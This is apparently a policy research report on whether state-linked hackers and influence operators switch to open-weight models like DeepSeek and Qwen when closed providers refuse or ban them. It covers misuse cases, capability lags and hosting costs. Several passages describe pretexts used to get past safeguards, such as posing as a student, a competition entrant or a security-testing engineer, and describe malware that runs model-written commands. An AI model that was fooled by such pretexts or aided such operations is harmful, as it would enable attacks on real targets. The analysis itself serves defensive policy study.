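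It is hard to generalise from the published cases because companies choose which ones to publish. Anthropic picks its most notable and novel cases, and writes that they are not typical of misuse. Long, ambitious operations probably appear more often than failed attempts, which would make the average state-linked actor look better supplied than it is. A company might also prefer cases that show its safeguards working, although Anthropic's report includes several in which they failed.

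The companies' interests may also affect which campaigns they publicize. OpenAI devoted its June report to two campaigns against American technology policy, and linked one of them to posts that attacked OpenAI. It had a reason to publicize the campaigns even though hardly anyone had seen the posts.

The known cases also tend to underrepresent the most disciplined state-linked groups, because providers attribute operations partly through users' mistakes, such as telling a chatbot where they work. An intelligence officer who never does so may appear in a provider's records as an ordinary customer, or as one banned account among millions. The known cases therefore give only a minimum for the number of state-linked groups that have had access.

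A provider also loses its best source of information about an actor when it bans them. OpenAI would not have known that the campaign against Japan's prime minister had gone ahead if the user had not kept returning to have reports edited. After the ban, OpenAI could no longer read the reports, and the staff who had run the campaign could continue with their other tools.

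## What do state-linked actors use when a closed model is unavailable?

Researchers have seen state-linked actors use mainly Chinese open-weight models as substitutes for closed ones, especially DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen. Many of these actors also use closed models. The evidence mainly concerns Chinese groups. Google's reports describe Iranian and North Korean groups using Gemini, but contain little information about what those groups would use without it.

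Use of open models is harder to observe than use of closed ones. OpenAI and Anthropic can examine what their customers send, but no provider sees what an intelligence service asks a model running on its own computers. Researchers learn of such use when malware contains a model's name, when hackers leave a server open, or when someone mentions the model to ChatGPT. The published cases therefore probably understate how much state-linked actors use open-weight models.

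### Chinese hacking groups and DeepSeek

TeamT5, a Taiwanese security research firm, obtained scripts and logs of hackers using DeepSeek throughout their operations, according to *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV in August 2026. TeamT5 says the hackers are affiliated with the Chinese government. One group, Grimfengxi, used DeepSeek to write code for exploiting software flaws. Another, Teleboyi, used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. A third, Huapi, attacked a Taiwanese company's email system with a Chinese model that was probably DeepSeek.

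Logs are good evidence of which model a group used, although TeamT5 could not always identify the model. The link to the Chinese government is TeamT5's judgement, and the story doesn't give the basis for it.

TeamT5 also says that state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI to do routine tasks and develop malware. This would be a gain in scale, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of more staff or new orders.

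Hackers can use DeepSeek's models through its app and API, or run the published weights themselves. Those who use the app or API could have done so even if DeepSeek had never published the weights, so the release added nothing for them. Attributing every attack involving DeepSeek to open weights would therefore overstate the release's effect. The Bloomberg story doesn't specify whether the three groups used DeepSeek's service or ran their own copies, but it reports that hackers like being able to customise the models, which suggests that some run their own.

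Similarly, attackers who use open-source software don't necessarily use an open-weight model. *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026), by the security company Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research team, describes attacks that used Cairn, an open-source framework for AI agents. *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the attackers spoke Chinese and gained access or data at 10 of at least 19 targeted organisations. Their language doesn't show who employed them, and such a framework can direct a closed model as well as an open one. For example, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in February 2026 that the Chinese group APT31 had used Gemini, a closed model, with Hexstrike, another open-source attack tool, while studying weaknesses in American targets.

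Less is public about the Chinese military. A November report on Chinese AI by the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) includes an annex on the military's Cyberspace Force and Zhipu, which develops the open-weight GLM models. A Chinese agency may not need published weights, since it could buy a model directly from a domestic developer. Such a model belongs under *d* in the formula, with the actor's own tools, because the agency would have it whether or not the public could download it.

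### Russian malware that calls Qwen

In June 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group found APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, using new malware against Ukraine. Google calls the malware PROMPTSTEAL, and Ukraine's computer emergency response team calls it LAMEHUG. It poses as an image generator while sending requests to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model. The model returns Windows commands for gathering details about the computer and copying the victim's documents. The malware runs these commands without checking them and sends the results to the attackers. Google had not previously seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

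The user and the model are both better established here than in most cases, because Google attributes the malware to APT28 without qualification and the malware's code specifies the model.

But APT28's malware reached Qwen through Hugging Face's API, not through a copy that APT28 ran itself. It probably used stolen access tokens, which work like the stolen keys described earlier. Hugging Face could disable the malware by cancelling the tokens, much as a closed provider could. APT28 could then run the same model on its own server, which it could not do with a closed model.

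Closed providers' blocks on Russia are unlikely to be why APT28 chose Qwen. The requests would have come from infected computers in Ukraine, so a block on Russian connections wouldn't have stopped them, and stolen keys also work for closed models. PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program that Google found in the same month, calls Gemini in a similar way. Google doesn't give a reason for APT28's choice. The group may have chosen Qwen because it already had Hugging Face tokens, a fairly small model is good enough for writing short commands, or it expected fewer refusals.

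### The operator whom ChatGPT refused

ChatGPT declined to help plan a Chinese campaign against Japan's prime minister. OpenAI saw the request and later read a progress report on the same campaign, so the case is rare evidence of what an operator did after a refusal and the closest thing to a natural experiment.

In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help design a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who had criticised China's human rights record in Inner Mongolia. The draft plan had six parts:

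- posting and amplifying negative comments about her;
- attacking her position on immigration, partly through complaints to politicians from fake foreign residents;
- stirring up complaints about the cost of living;
- accusing her of far-right sympathies;
- directing public anger at US tariffs;
- spreading positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan. About two weeks later, the user returned and asked it to polish a report on the campaign's progress. The report covered the first five topics but not Inner Mongolia. According to the report, the operators had started several hashtags and asked Japanese influencers for support.

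OpenAI found one of the hashtags on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv, along with memes that matched the plan. One Pixiv account had labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, but OpenAI doesn't think its models produced them.

The campaign reached almost nobody. The most popular meme that OpenAI found on Pixiv had 108 views, no YouTube video had more than four, and most of the posts on X drew no response. The user reported that platforms removed nearly 200 of the operation's accounts within days.

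The refusal evidently didn't stop the campaign, but it is hard to tell how much it hindered the operators. They already had a detailed plan, and the user claimed that 300 people in one province worked on such operations, so they could have finished the planning without AI. OpenAI doesn't know whether another model replaced ChatGPT for this task.

One of the user's other reports claimed that teams in the province had experimented with substitutes, namely DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and YOLOv8, a model that recognises objects in images. The reports described using AI, mostly on the operators' own computers, to monitor and profile people, translate, write posts and handle internal paperwork. OpenAI could not confirm any of this, and it doesn't report whether the teams adopted these models before or after the refusal. If they adopted them earlier, the refusal can't have been the reason.

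As with the Rybar posts, the size of an account's following can affect a post's reach more than who or what wrote the text, so the campaign's tiny audience doesn't show that its tools were worse than ChatGPT. The Chinese teams had poor results more generally. The user reported that one unit had made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them received more than 300 shares or comments.

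The case also tests a refusal rather than a ban, because the user still had a working account.

Other actors reacted to refusals by inventing harmless reasons for their requests. After Gemini declined to identify weaknesses in a hacked system, a China-linked user claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition and got useful answers. The Iranian group TEMP.Zagros posed as a student finishing a university project. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which reported both cases in November 2025, doesn't describe either actor moving to an open model.

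### Several models in one operation

State-linked actors often use several models at once. In October 2025 OpenAI found that they typically planned with ChatGPT and used other models to carry out the work, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks*. A Russian influence operator had ChatGPT write prompts that seemed to be for another company's video model. A group of Chinese-language accounts wanted to run an automated system for sending deceptive emails on DeepSeek, and used ChatGPT to research and improve it. OpenAI also confirmed that it banned an actor whom Anthropic had caught using Claude.

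Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said that a company sees "just a glimpse" of how a state-linked actor uses a particular model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) repeated the point in February, using a Chinese influence operator as its example.

When an actor combines models, a ban from one removes only part of its tools. Whether an open-weight release can replace that part depends on what the closed model was doing. If the email group lost ChatGPT after finishing its system, it could keep running the system on DeepSeek, and a better open model would improve the system immediately. If the group lost ChatGPT halfway through building the system, it might never finish, and a better open model would help little unless that model could also do the remaining design work.

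In such an operation, the open and closed models are complements. The email group is only weak evidence that this happens in practice, because the users described what they wanted to do and Axios doesn't report whether they did it.

Some groups also keep several closed models available. Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) reported in February that TEMP.Hex, a group based in China, had used Gemini and other AI tools to compile information on people in Pakistan. GTIG identified the group described earlier, which pools accounts from several providers, as UNC5673, and its activity overlaps with TEMP.Hex's. If one provider bans such a group, the group may have another closed model ready before it needs an open one.

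### An "independent" model that ran on Gemini

Criminals also sell AI services that they present as independent of the big companies. The sellers of one service, Xanthorox, advertised it as a "bespoke, privacy preserving self-hosted AI" for writing malware and planning email scams. Google Threat Intelligence Group investigated in early 2026 and found that Xanthorox had no model of its own. It used open-source tools to pass customers' requests to several commercial AI products, including Gemini. Google disabled the accounts and projects it found.

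Google concluded from cases like Xanthorox that attackers struggle to build custom models and rely on established ones instead. Xanthorox suggests that the operators of one of the better-known criminal services found it easier or more profitable to resell closed models than to host an open one. It doesn't show that attackers can't use open-weight models, because downloading a model is much easier than building one, and anyone with suitable hardware can run Qwen without training anything.

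Xanthorox also shows the risk of taking attackers' descriptions of their tools at face value. An analyst who believed the advertisement would have concluded that Xanthorox's customers had a private model that no provider could take away. They had indirect access to Gemini and other products, so their access belonged under *q* and *c*. It could end at any time, and the companies could see the requests that reached their models.

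Google doesn't report any state-linked customers of Xanthorox, and a government needs such a service less than a lone criminal does. Still, state-linked users can be misled in the same way. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed customers' requests to Claude, and one of those customers was probably connected to the Chinese military.

The Chinese influence operator's claims about DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 need similar caution. The operator was writing progress reports, probably for superiors, and may have exaggerated how advanced the teams were. But the claims are plausible, because OpenAI had already found other users from China trying to use open-weight models to monitor social media and write deceptive emails.

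### Exclusion, secrecy or price?

An actor may choose an open-weight model because a provider's block, ownership rule or ban keeps it from using a closed one. Or it may have access to a closed model but not want the provider to see its work. The open model may also be cheaper or more convenient. Only the first reason, exclusion, supports the claim that a ban pushed the actor towards open models. Avoiding refusals counts as convenience here, because refusals also affect people with valid accounts.

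The most detailed evidence of motive comes from a hacker in Zhuhai, China, whom Unit 42 has not tied to any government. In July 2026 Unit 42 described how the hacker connected DeepSeek to Hermes Agent, an open-source program that lets a model carry out tasks by itself. In a session in May, DeepSeek found 84 servers running a program with a known flaw, but the attack failed because of the servers' settings. It then selected a more promising flaw, in the automation software n8n, and found three vulnerable servers in China. That attack also failed, because the pages it relied on required a login. Unit 42 estimates that DeepSeek did hundreds of hours of target analysis in minutes.

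The hacker had more success working by hand, and stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 servers.

The hacker also set up two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, through an intermediary service. The recovered records show that the hacker only tested the connection to Claude Code. They contain signs of heavier Codex use, but the hacker had turned off response storage. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules, and that it had disabled an account probably linked to the hacker after repeated attempts.

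Unit 42 concludes that these controls probably led the hacker to choose DeepSeek for its weaker safeguards, but it notes that the hacker's light use of Western tools is also consistent with comparing products. Unit 42 doesn't report whether OpenAI closed the account before or after the hacker settled on DeepSeek, so the ban may have had no influence. The block on China wasn't decisive, because the hacker had found a way to connect to both American tools.

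The hacker used DeepSeek's own API, which DeepSeek could have offered without publishing its models, so this is not a clear case of a hacker benefiting from open weights either.

TeamT5's researchers say the state-affiliated hackers they studied prefer DeepSeek because it is cheap to run and fairly powerful, and has weak safeguards against hacking. They had found no attack that used Moonshot's stronger Kimi K3, which they think is too expensive for hackers to run. This is informed opinion, not the hackers' own explanation, but it fits their choice of a weaker Chinese model over a stronger one. Exclusion from American models can't explain that choice.

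*CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) quotes a November warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that attackers were running AI agents at low cost with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The warning covers attackers in general, not just state-linked ones. It suggests that by late 2026 an attacker without a normal account had two inexpensive options, and that only the open models depended on published weights.

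The Chinese influence teams reportedly ran AI models on their own computers, plausibly for secrecy. But the user also asked ChatGPT to edit reports on covert operations, so at least one person involved was careless about what an American company could see. The user might have been breaking the teams' rules. The teams might also have chosen local models to save money.

The hacker in Zhuhai took more care. Unit 42 thinks the hacker used an intermediary to make requests to the American tools harder to trace, although this could also have been a way around the regional block. The hacker connected to DeepSeek directly. But the AI agent, responding to a command, began sharing files from the wrong folder, which exposed the hacker's tools, target lists and access keys to anyone who found the server.

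| Case | How the model ran | Link to a state | Evidence of motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL | Qwen on Hugging Face, probably with stolen tokens | Google attributes it to a group backed by the Russian government | None reported |
| Grimfengxi, Teleboyi and Huapi | DeepSeek (probably, in Huapi's case); hosting not reported | TeamT5 says they are affiliated with the Chinese government | Low cost and weak safeguards, in TeamT5's view |
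| Chinese influence teams | DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 on their own computers, according to the user | OpenAI links the user to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement | None reported; secrecy is possible |
| Hacker in Zhuhai | DeepSeek's own API | None reported | Avoiding refusals, in Unit 42's view |

None of these cases shows that a ban or regional block pushed a state-linked actor to an open-weight model. Such a switch could go unnoticed, because an actor who switched after a ban would disappear from the provider's records, and researchers who later found it using an open model might not know about the ban.

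Some Chinese groups go to considerable trouble to keep using closed models even though they can easily get DeepSeek. TeamT5 says a group called Slime22 used Claude Code to move through a Taiwanese technology company's network, and got past Claude's safeguards by posing as an engineer doing security tests. The security firm CyCraft found that a Chinese company selling hacking tools had used ChatGPT to help build software for decrypting a stolen database of Signal messages. The Chinese company had about ten employees and sold to at least four hacking groups. One of those groups' activity overlaps with that of Mustang Panda, which the US Justice Department says the Chinese government backs.

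These choices suggest that for some tasks *c* is still higher than *o*, the chance of success with an earlier open model, even after allowing for the effort of getting access. They also make it less likely that every group using DeepSeek does so because it has no alternative.

A group's reason for choosing an open-weight model affects whether it benefits from the next release. A group that chose DeepSeek for its price would gain from a better, equally cheap open model whether or not OpenAI had banned the group. To tell whether a wave of bans had caused a rise in attacks using open-weight models, an analyst would need to know when each group lost its closed model and what it was using before then.

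## How good are the substitutes, and who can run them?

In the second half of 2026, the best open-weight models were roughly two to seven months behind the best closed ones, depending on the model and the test. This lag measures what an actor loses when it is barred from closed models. A new open-weight release helps that actor only to the extent that it is better than the open models the actor could already download, and only if the actor has hardware that can run it. The largest models need far more than a desktop computer.

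### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure the lag between open and closed models in time. They take an open model's score on a set of tests, find the first closed model that scored as high, and count the time between the two releases.

The estimates differ mainly in which tests they use. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. *Open-weight models* collects estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI, most of which use Epoch AI's own index of many benchmarks. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) applies Epoch AI's separate cybersecurity index to Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete, using data from the evaluator METR.

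Two government institutes run their own tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, gave models 70 short cybersecurity tasks, with five attempts at each, and simulated attacks on whole networks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) covers software, science and mathematics as well as cybersecurity in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The longest lag in the table comes from an earlier CAISI evaluation, summarised in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

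| Estimate | Open model | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days at release, 93 days by December 3 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | General | 175 days at release |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Leading open models | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
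| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General; cyber | About 6 months; about 4 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average of the best open models since January | General | 4 months |
| Digital Watch, on CAISI's tests of April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |

Bengio and colleagues put the lag at under a year (six months to a year, according to Zhang), but they wrote before most of these models came out. In cybersecurity, AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so that gap has probably narrowed. Epoch AI estimated the general lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, which shows no clear trend.

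Kimi K3.1 Pro has two lag figures because the lag grows by a day for every day without a better open model. When Moonshot published the weights on November 4, the model matched a version of Claude that Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. An analyst judging a release should use the lag on the release date, but the later figure better describes what a barred actor was missing in December.

In Mozilla's analysis, the length of task that closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, so the estimated lag of 4.4 months means that the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open ones can. For open models, task length doubles every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but Mozilla notes that the gap reopens with each round of releases.

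Public benchmarks can make an open model look closer to the frontier than it is. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares models on 17 benchmarks. Open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. One likely reason is that developers can train for a public test. Zhipu, for instance, claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On CAISI's own unpublished test, the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

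There is much less public evidence on biology. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b found only small differences between leading open and closed models, but those models are now more than a year old. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions, but it measured how often and in how much detail the model answered, not whether the answers were correct, so the results can't be used to estimate how far GLM-5.2 lags behind closed models.

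### Why the gap between open models matters more

When an actor has no access to a closed model, *c* drops out of the formula, and the actor's uplift depends only on how much better the release is than their substitute. Improvements in the best closed models would not change this uplift.

How much a new open model adds depends on which models an actor could already use. CAISI (2026) and AISI tested Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, on a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable US models and step 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the best open model for such work. A developer could reasonably have described Kimi K3 as well behind the frontier, and on this test it added nothing for someone with full use of the best closed models. Someone who had only GLM-5.2 would have gained six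 steps.

Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a route to the target, so real networks should be harder to attack. CAISI and AISI switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary account holder might get less from those models than the test suggests, and might therefore gain something from Kimi K3.

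A release that is far behind the closed frontier can also add almost nothing for anyone if a similar open-weight model is already available. GLM-5.2 came out about two months after DeepSeek V4 Pro, and CAISI's scores for the two were similar on most tests.

| CAISI test | DeepSeek V4 Pro (earlier open model) | GLM-5.2 (new open model) | Best closed model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting programs in another language | 43.8% | 41.7% | 80.1% |
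| Fixing faults in real software | 73.6% | 75.3% | 89.6% |
| Olympiad science problems | 73.5% | 74.5% | 83.0% |
| Cybersecurity puzzles | 32% (estimated) | 39.3% | 70.5% |

A barred actor who already had DeepSeek V4 Pro gained nothing from GLM-5.2 at rewriting programs, even though both models were more than 35 points behind the best closed model on that task. On the cybersecurity puzzles, the actor gained about 7 points. Analysts therefore need to compare open models on the task in question, because a small general improvement can hide a larger one in a dangerous area.

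GLM-5.3 improved unevenly in this way. It scored 54.4%, more than double its predecessor's score, on ExploitBench, a test of writing code that exploits known flaws in Google's Chrome browser, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that the model's ability to develop such code had more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In a controlled test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each.

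In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compare GLM-5.3's ability to build such attacks with that of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier and offered only to selected partners. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, but the ExploitBench scores are consistent with their comparison. CAISI had measured 57.2% for Mythos Preview and about 40% for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which were on general sale. GLM-5.3 may therefore have added some capability even for people with access to Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, though less than for people who had only open models.

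The improvement credited to a release also depends on which other models come out around the same time. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 24% and Kimi K3 at 32% on ExploitBench, so Kimi K3 added 8 points for a barred actor in July. GLM-5.3 added about 22 more soon afterwards. (These figures are approximate because Zhipu and CAISI ran the test differently.) If Moonshot had withheld Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 would have added about 30 points by itself. Withholding Kimi K3 would have delayed the first 8 points by weeks.

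Amazon published Ergo's weights on December 1. Ergo was the best American open model, but it scored 323 on Raschka's index, below the 337 scored by China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Unless Ergo is better at a particular task or easier to run, it adds little for an actor who is barred from closed models but can already use Kimi.

These scores don't measure an actor's chance of success, and the same improvement helps more on some tasks than on others. On CAISI's scale of overall ability, 400 points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so 100 points multiply them by about 1.78. A 100-point improvement therefore raises a 20% chance of solving a task to about 31%, but a 1% chance only to about 1.8% and a 90% chance only to about 94%. A new release most helps an actor barred from closed models with tasks that its old model sometimes solved but often failed.

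### How much computing power the largest models need

Anyone can download Kimi K3, but few people own a computer that can run it at a useful speed. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). The memory needed to hold them is:

*memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8*

Developers can round the weights so that each takes fewer bits, which saves memory but can make the model less accurate. The table shows the minimum number of Nvidia H200 chips needed to hold Kimi K3. The H200 is a common data-centre chip with 141 gigabytes of memory.

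| Bits per weight | Memory for the weights | H200 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.6 terabytes | 40 |
| 8 | 2.8 terabytes | 20 |
| 4 | 1.4 terabytes | 10 |

Data-centre servers usually hold eight of these chips, so the 8-bit version needs three servers and the 4-bit version needs two. The model also needs memory for the text it is processing, which can be a lot when an agent runs for hours. A good gaming computer has a graphics card with perhaps 32 gigabytes of memory, so even the 4-bit version would need 44 such cards. A user could keep most of the weights in slower memory, but the model would then be far too slow for many automated attacks.

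CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at 8-bit precision on rented data-centre chips and checked that the lower precision had not significantly reduced its performance. 8-bit precision is therefore a reasonable assumption for a large model.

Fine-tuning every weight, the standard way to retrain a model, takes much more memory than running it. It needs about 16 bytes per weight because the computer must also store the planned changes and a record of earlier ones. For Kimi K3, that comes to about 45 terabytes, which requires at least 318 H200 chips. Another method, LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. It needs only a little more memory than running the model, which for Kimi K3 still means several servers.

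Tse and colleagues conclude that misuse risk from the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning these models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. Their framework distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers with a single server, professional teams that can retrain a whole model, and actors with resources comparable to an AI developer's. Zhipu, which publishes some of the largest open models as Z.AI, co-wrote the framework and benefits if people accept this conclusion. But the memory estimate supports it, since Kimi K3 wouldn't fit on a skilled developer's single server of eight H200 chips, even at 4 bits.

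Ordinary users can download copies whose safeguards someone else has removed, but they still need somewhere to run them. They can also wait for smaller models to improve. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best AI models within a year. A very large release by itself adds nothing for a barred actor with one such card, and the important release for that actor is the next good small model.

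A new model doesn't always require new hardware. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Zhipu built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and got all of the improvement from further training. A group already running GLM-5.2 could probably run GLM-5.3 on the same machines. A very well-resourced group might have achieved part of the improvement by doing its own further training on GLM-5.2, in which case it gained less from GLM-5.3 than the difference between the two scores suggests.

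### Rented hosting

An actor without enough hardware can rent it. Some companies run open models and charge for each request, which is cheap because many customers share the same machines. AISI estimated that one long simulated cyberattack would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 at its developer's advertised price. An actor who wants privacy can instead rent whole servers and run its own copy. Assuming each chip costs $4 an hour, three servers for Kimi K3 would cost about $2,300 a day, whether or not the actor used them.

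Most lone criminals can't afford a few months at that price, but a state hacking unit can. The unit's main difficulty is finding a company that will rent to it. A hosting company can ask for identification, refuse a sanctioned customer and close an account, much as the provider of a closed model can. If the hosting company runs the model itself, it can also screen requests. A company that only rents out servers can usually see who is paying and how much computing power they use, but not what they ask the model.

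Banning an actor from a hosted open-weight model is less effective than banning it from a closed model, because the actor can use the same weights through another host. Only Anthropic and its cloud partners can lawfully offer Claude, so Anthropic can set rules for all of them. Any company with enough chips can offer Kimi K3, including companies in countries that don't enforce US sanctions.

Checks by hosting companies still reduce the uplift from a release. In the earlier invented example, a fully barred actor gains 0.10. If it can rent suitable servers only 70% of the time and otherwise has to use an older model on its own computer, its average gain falls to 0.07.

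### China, Russia, Iran and North Korea

Providers of closed models exclude all four countries, but the countries have very different substitutes. China has the strongest open-weight developers in the world and makes its own AI chips. Russia's domestic models, such as Sber's GigaChat and Yandex's YandexGPT, are not among the leaders. Iran has smaller Persian-language models, and North Korea has no publicly known model of comparable size. None of the last three makes advanced AI chips, and US export controls bar them from buying American ones.

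The United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10%, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Russia, Iran and North Korea share the remaining 18% with every other country, including Europe, Japan and the Gulf states, so they probably have very little.

A country's total chip supply matters more for training a model than for running one. A government that could never train a model like Kimi K3 may still be able to smuggle in 24 chips to run one, or rent them through a front company. North Korea's hackers steal large amounts of cryptocurrency, so the country may have more trouble obtaining the chips than paying for them.

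| Country | Best model without a new Chinese open release | Computing power | Likely uplift from the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | The same model, through its developer | Large, with domestic chips | Little or none |
| Russia | An older open model or a weaker domestic one | Limited, with imported chips | Higher |
| Iran | An older open model | Very limited | Higher, if it can run the model |
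| North Korea | An older open model | Very limited | Higher, if it can run the model |

China's agencies gain little from publication because they don't have to wait for the weights. Before Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3, it let selected partners test the model. ChinaTechNews names several Chinese security companies among them, including Qi An Xin and Venustech. These companies were looking for software flaws to report, and their involvement doesn't show that any intelligence agency had the model. But if an agency can get the same early access, *d* equals *m* and the uplift from publication is zero.

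The other three governments can't rely on a Chinese company's cooperation in the same way. But they might be able to pay for its online service, since the American providers' country lists don't apply to it. In that case, publishing the weights would add less than the table suggests. It would mainly let a Russian or Iranian agency hide its work from the Chinese company and keep using the model if that company, or the Chinese government, cut off access.

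If an American open release were better than any Chinese model at a dangerous task, China's agencies would gain from it as well, and they have more computing power to run and retrain it than the other three governments do.

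## How do current risk assessments describe the actors they worry about?

AI developers usually describe potential attackers by their skill and money. They rarely consider whether an attacker can already use another company's closed model. A developer might therefore write in its safety policy that it worries about a well-funded team of experts, without specifying which AI tools it assumes that team has.

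### Twelve safety policies

Many large AI companies publish safety policies that commit them to testing new models for dangerous abilities and adding safeguards if a model crosses a set threshold. Zhang read the policies of the twelve leading developers that had published one by April 21, 2026, and copied out every description of an attacker from the passages on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

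| Developer | Attackers seeking such weapons | Attackers using computers |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who isn't an expert in the subject | Moderately skilled, with roughly undergraduate knowledge |
| Anthropic | From people with basic technical training to well-resourced teams | None described |
| G42 | Someone with introductory biology | "A determined actor" |
| Google DeepMind | Low to medium resources | Well-resourced state actors |
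| Magic | Non-experts and experts | A talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing |
| Meta | Low, moderate or high skill, some with extensive resources | None directly; Meta uses a month of expert teams' work as a yardstick |
| Microsoft | From a general science education to a PhD | From low skill to well-resourced experts |
| OpenAI | Novices with basic relevant training, experts and terrorists | "Unilateral actors" and professional hackers |
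| Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia, xAI | None described | None described |

Magic's description of a hacker is the most concrete, and a tester could work from it. Labels such as "low-skilled" and "well-resourced" are much less specific. For example, Zhang asks whether a tester should give a model five attempts at a task or 100, which depends on how much time and money the attacker has.

Only Google DeepMind's descriptions mention states. Anthropic comes close when it refers to attackers "not bound by a credible governance regime", which could include some governments. But the staff of such a government can still have Claude accounts.

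None of the descriptions Zhang quotes covers access to other companies' closed models. Meta considers whether attackers can get computing power, restricted materials and laboratories. OpenAI adjusts its testing to "the level of expected access", but the phrase refers to access to the model OpenAI is assessing.

The survey leaves out companies that had published no policy. Zhang notes that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have disclosed little about the attackers they consider, even though they can't recall a model after releasing it. They may still consider attackers internally. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon also publish weights, and the table includes their descriptions of attackers.

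Published testing of open-weight models is also limited. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) reviewed 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. The developers of only one family followed all four evaluation practices that the paper recommends, and the developers of most families followed none.

### Zhang's six attributes

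Zhang proposes that developers describe attackers using the same six attributes, so that readers can tell whether two companies tested for the same kind of attacker. The infrastructure attribute has four tiers and the others have five.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Types prompts into existing services | Makes breakthroughs in what AI can do |
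| Prior knowledge | Knows nothing about the relevant field | Has mastered the field and can innovate |
| Organisation | One person or a cluster of up to four | An institution with 100 or more members |
| Operational infrastructure | Equipment and software that anyone can get | Large, permanent facilities |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Under a day | Over six months |

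Zhang based the money tiers on what attackers have spent. In a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all cost less than about $50,000. At the other extreme, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent roughly $69 million in today's money on making the nerve agent sarin. The time tiers have a weaker basis because they combine the time terrorists spend planning with the time hackers spend inside a network before anyone notices. Zhang acknowledges that these are different phases of an attack.

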